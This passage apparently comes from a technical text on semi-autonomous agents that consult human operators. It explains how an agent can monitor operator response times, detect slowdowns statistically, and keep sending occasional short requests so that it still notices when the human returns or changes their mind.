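The share of requests answered before the take-back time is the easiest thing to monitor. In the running example, it should be 60%. If the mean response time rises to 20 minutes, the share falls to 21%. An alarm that sounds when operators answer two or fewer of ten requests in time has a 66% chance of detecting this change and a 1.2% chance of sounding when nothing has changed. Checking the latest ten requests after each new one would cause more false alarms.

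The agent can also update the odds of a slowdown after each request. When it compares a mean response time of 20 minutes with one of 5 minutes, each request that goes unanswered for 4.62 minutes doubles the odds of the slower rate, and each answer within that time cuts them to between a quarter and a half of their previous value. If the probability of a slowdown was initially 5%, five requests in a row that go unanswered for 4.62 minutes raise it to 63%.

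Several other records help to locate the cause:

- **Late answers.** The agent should log answers that arrive after it has taken control back. With exponential response times, they should come five minutes later on average. A much longer delay points to a second, slower mode.
- **Time to open and time to answer.** A long gap before the operator opens a request suggests absence, a lost message or a queue. A long gap afterwards suggests harder questions or a tired operator.
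- **Overrides, reversals and results.** These can reveal a change in answer quality that response times would miss.
- **Predicted and achieved utility.** If the average result stays below the planner's forecast, some input is wrong, even if the other records look normal.

None of these records help once the agent has stopped asking. In the simulated obstacle-passing task of Basich and colleagues, the car learned to do everything unsupervised and received no feedback from then on, so it could not have noticed if the person had changed their mind. An agent that has given up on a slow operator should therefore send an occasional request with a short time limit. In the running example, asking and waiting one minute loses only about 0.05 if the mean response time is still 20 minutes. The chance of an answer within that minute is 5% at the slow rate and 18% at the old one, so the agent needs a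 few dozen such requests to tell the two rates apart reliably. With a signal that the operator is back at the desk, it could tell sooner.
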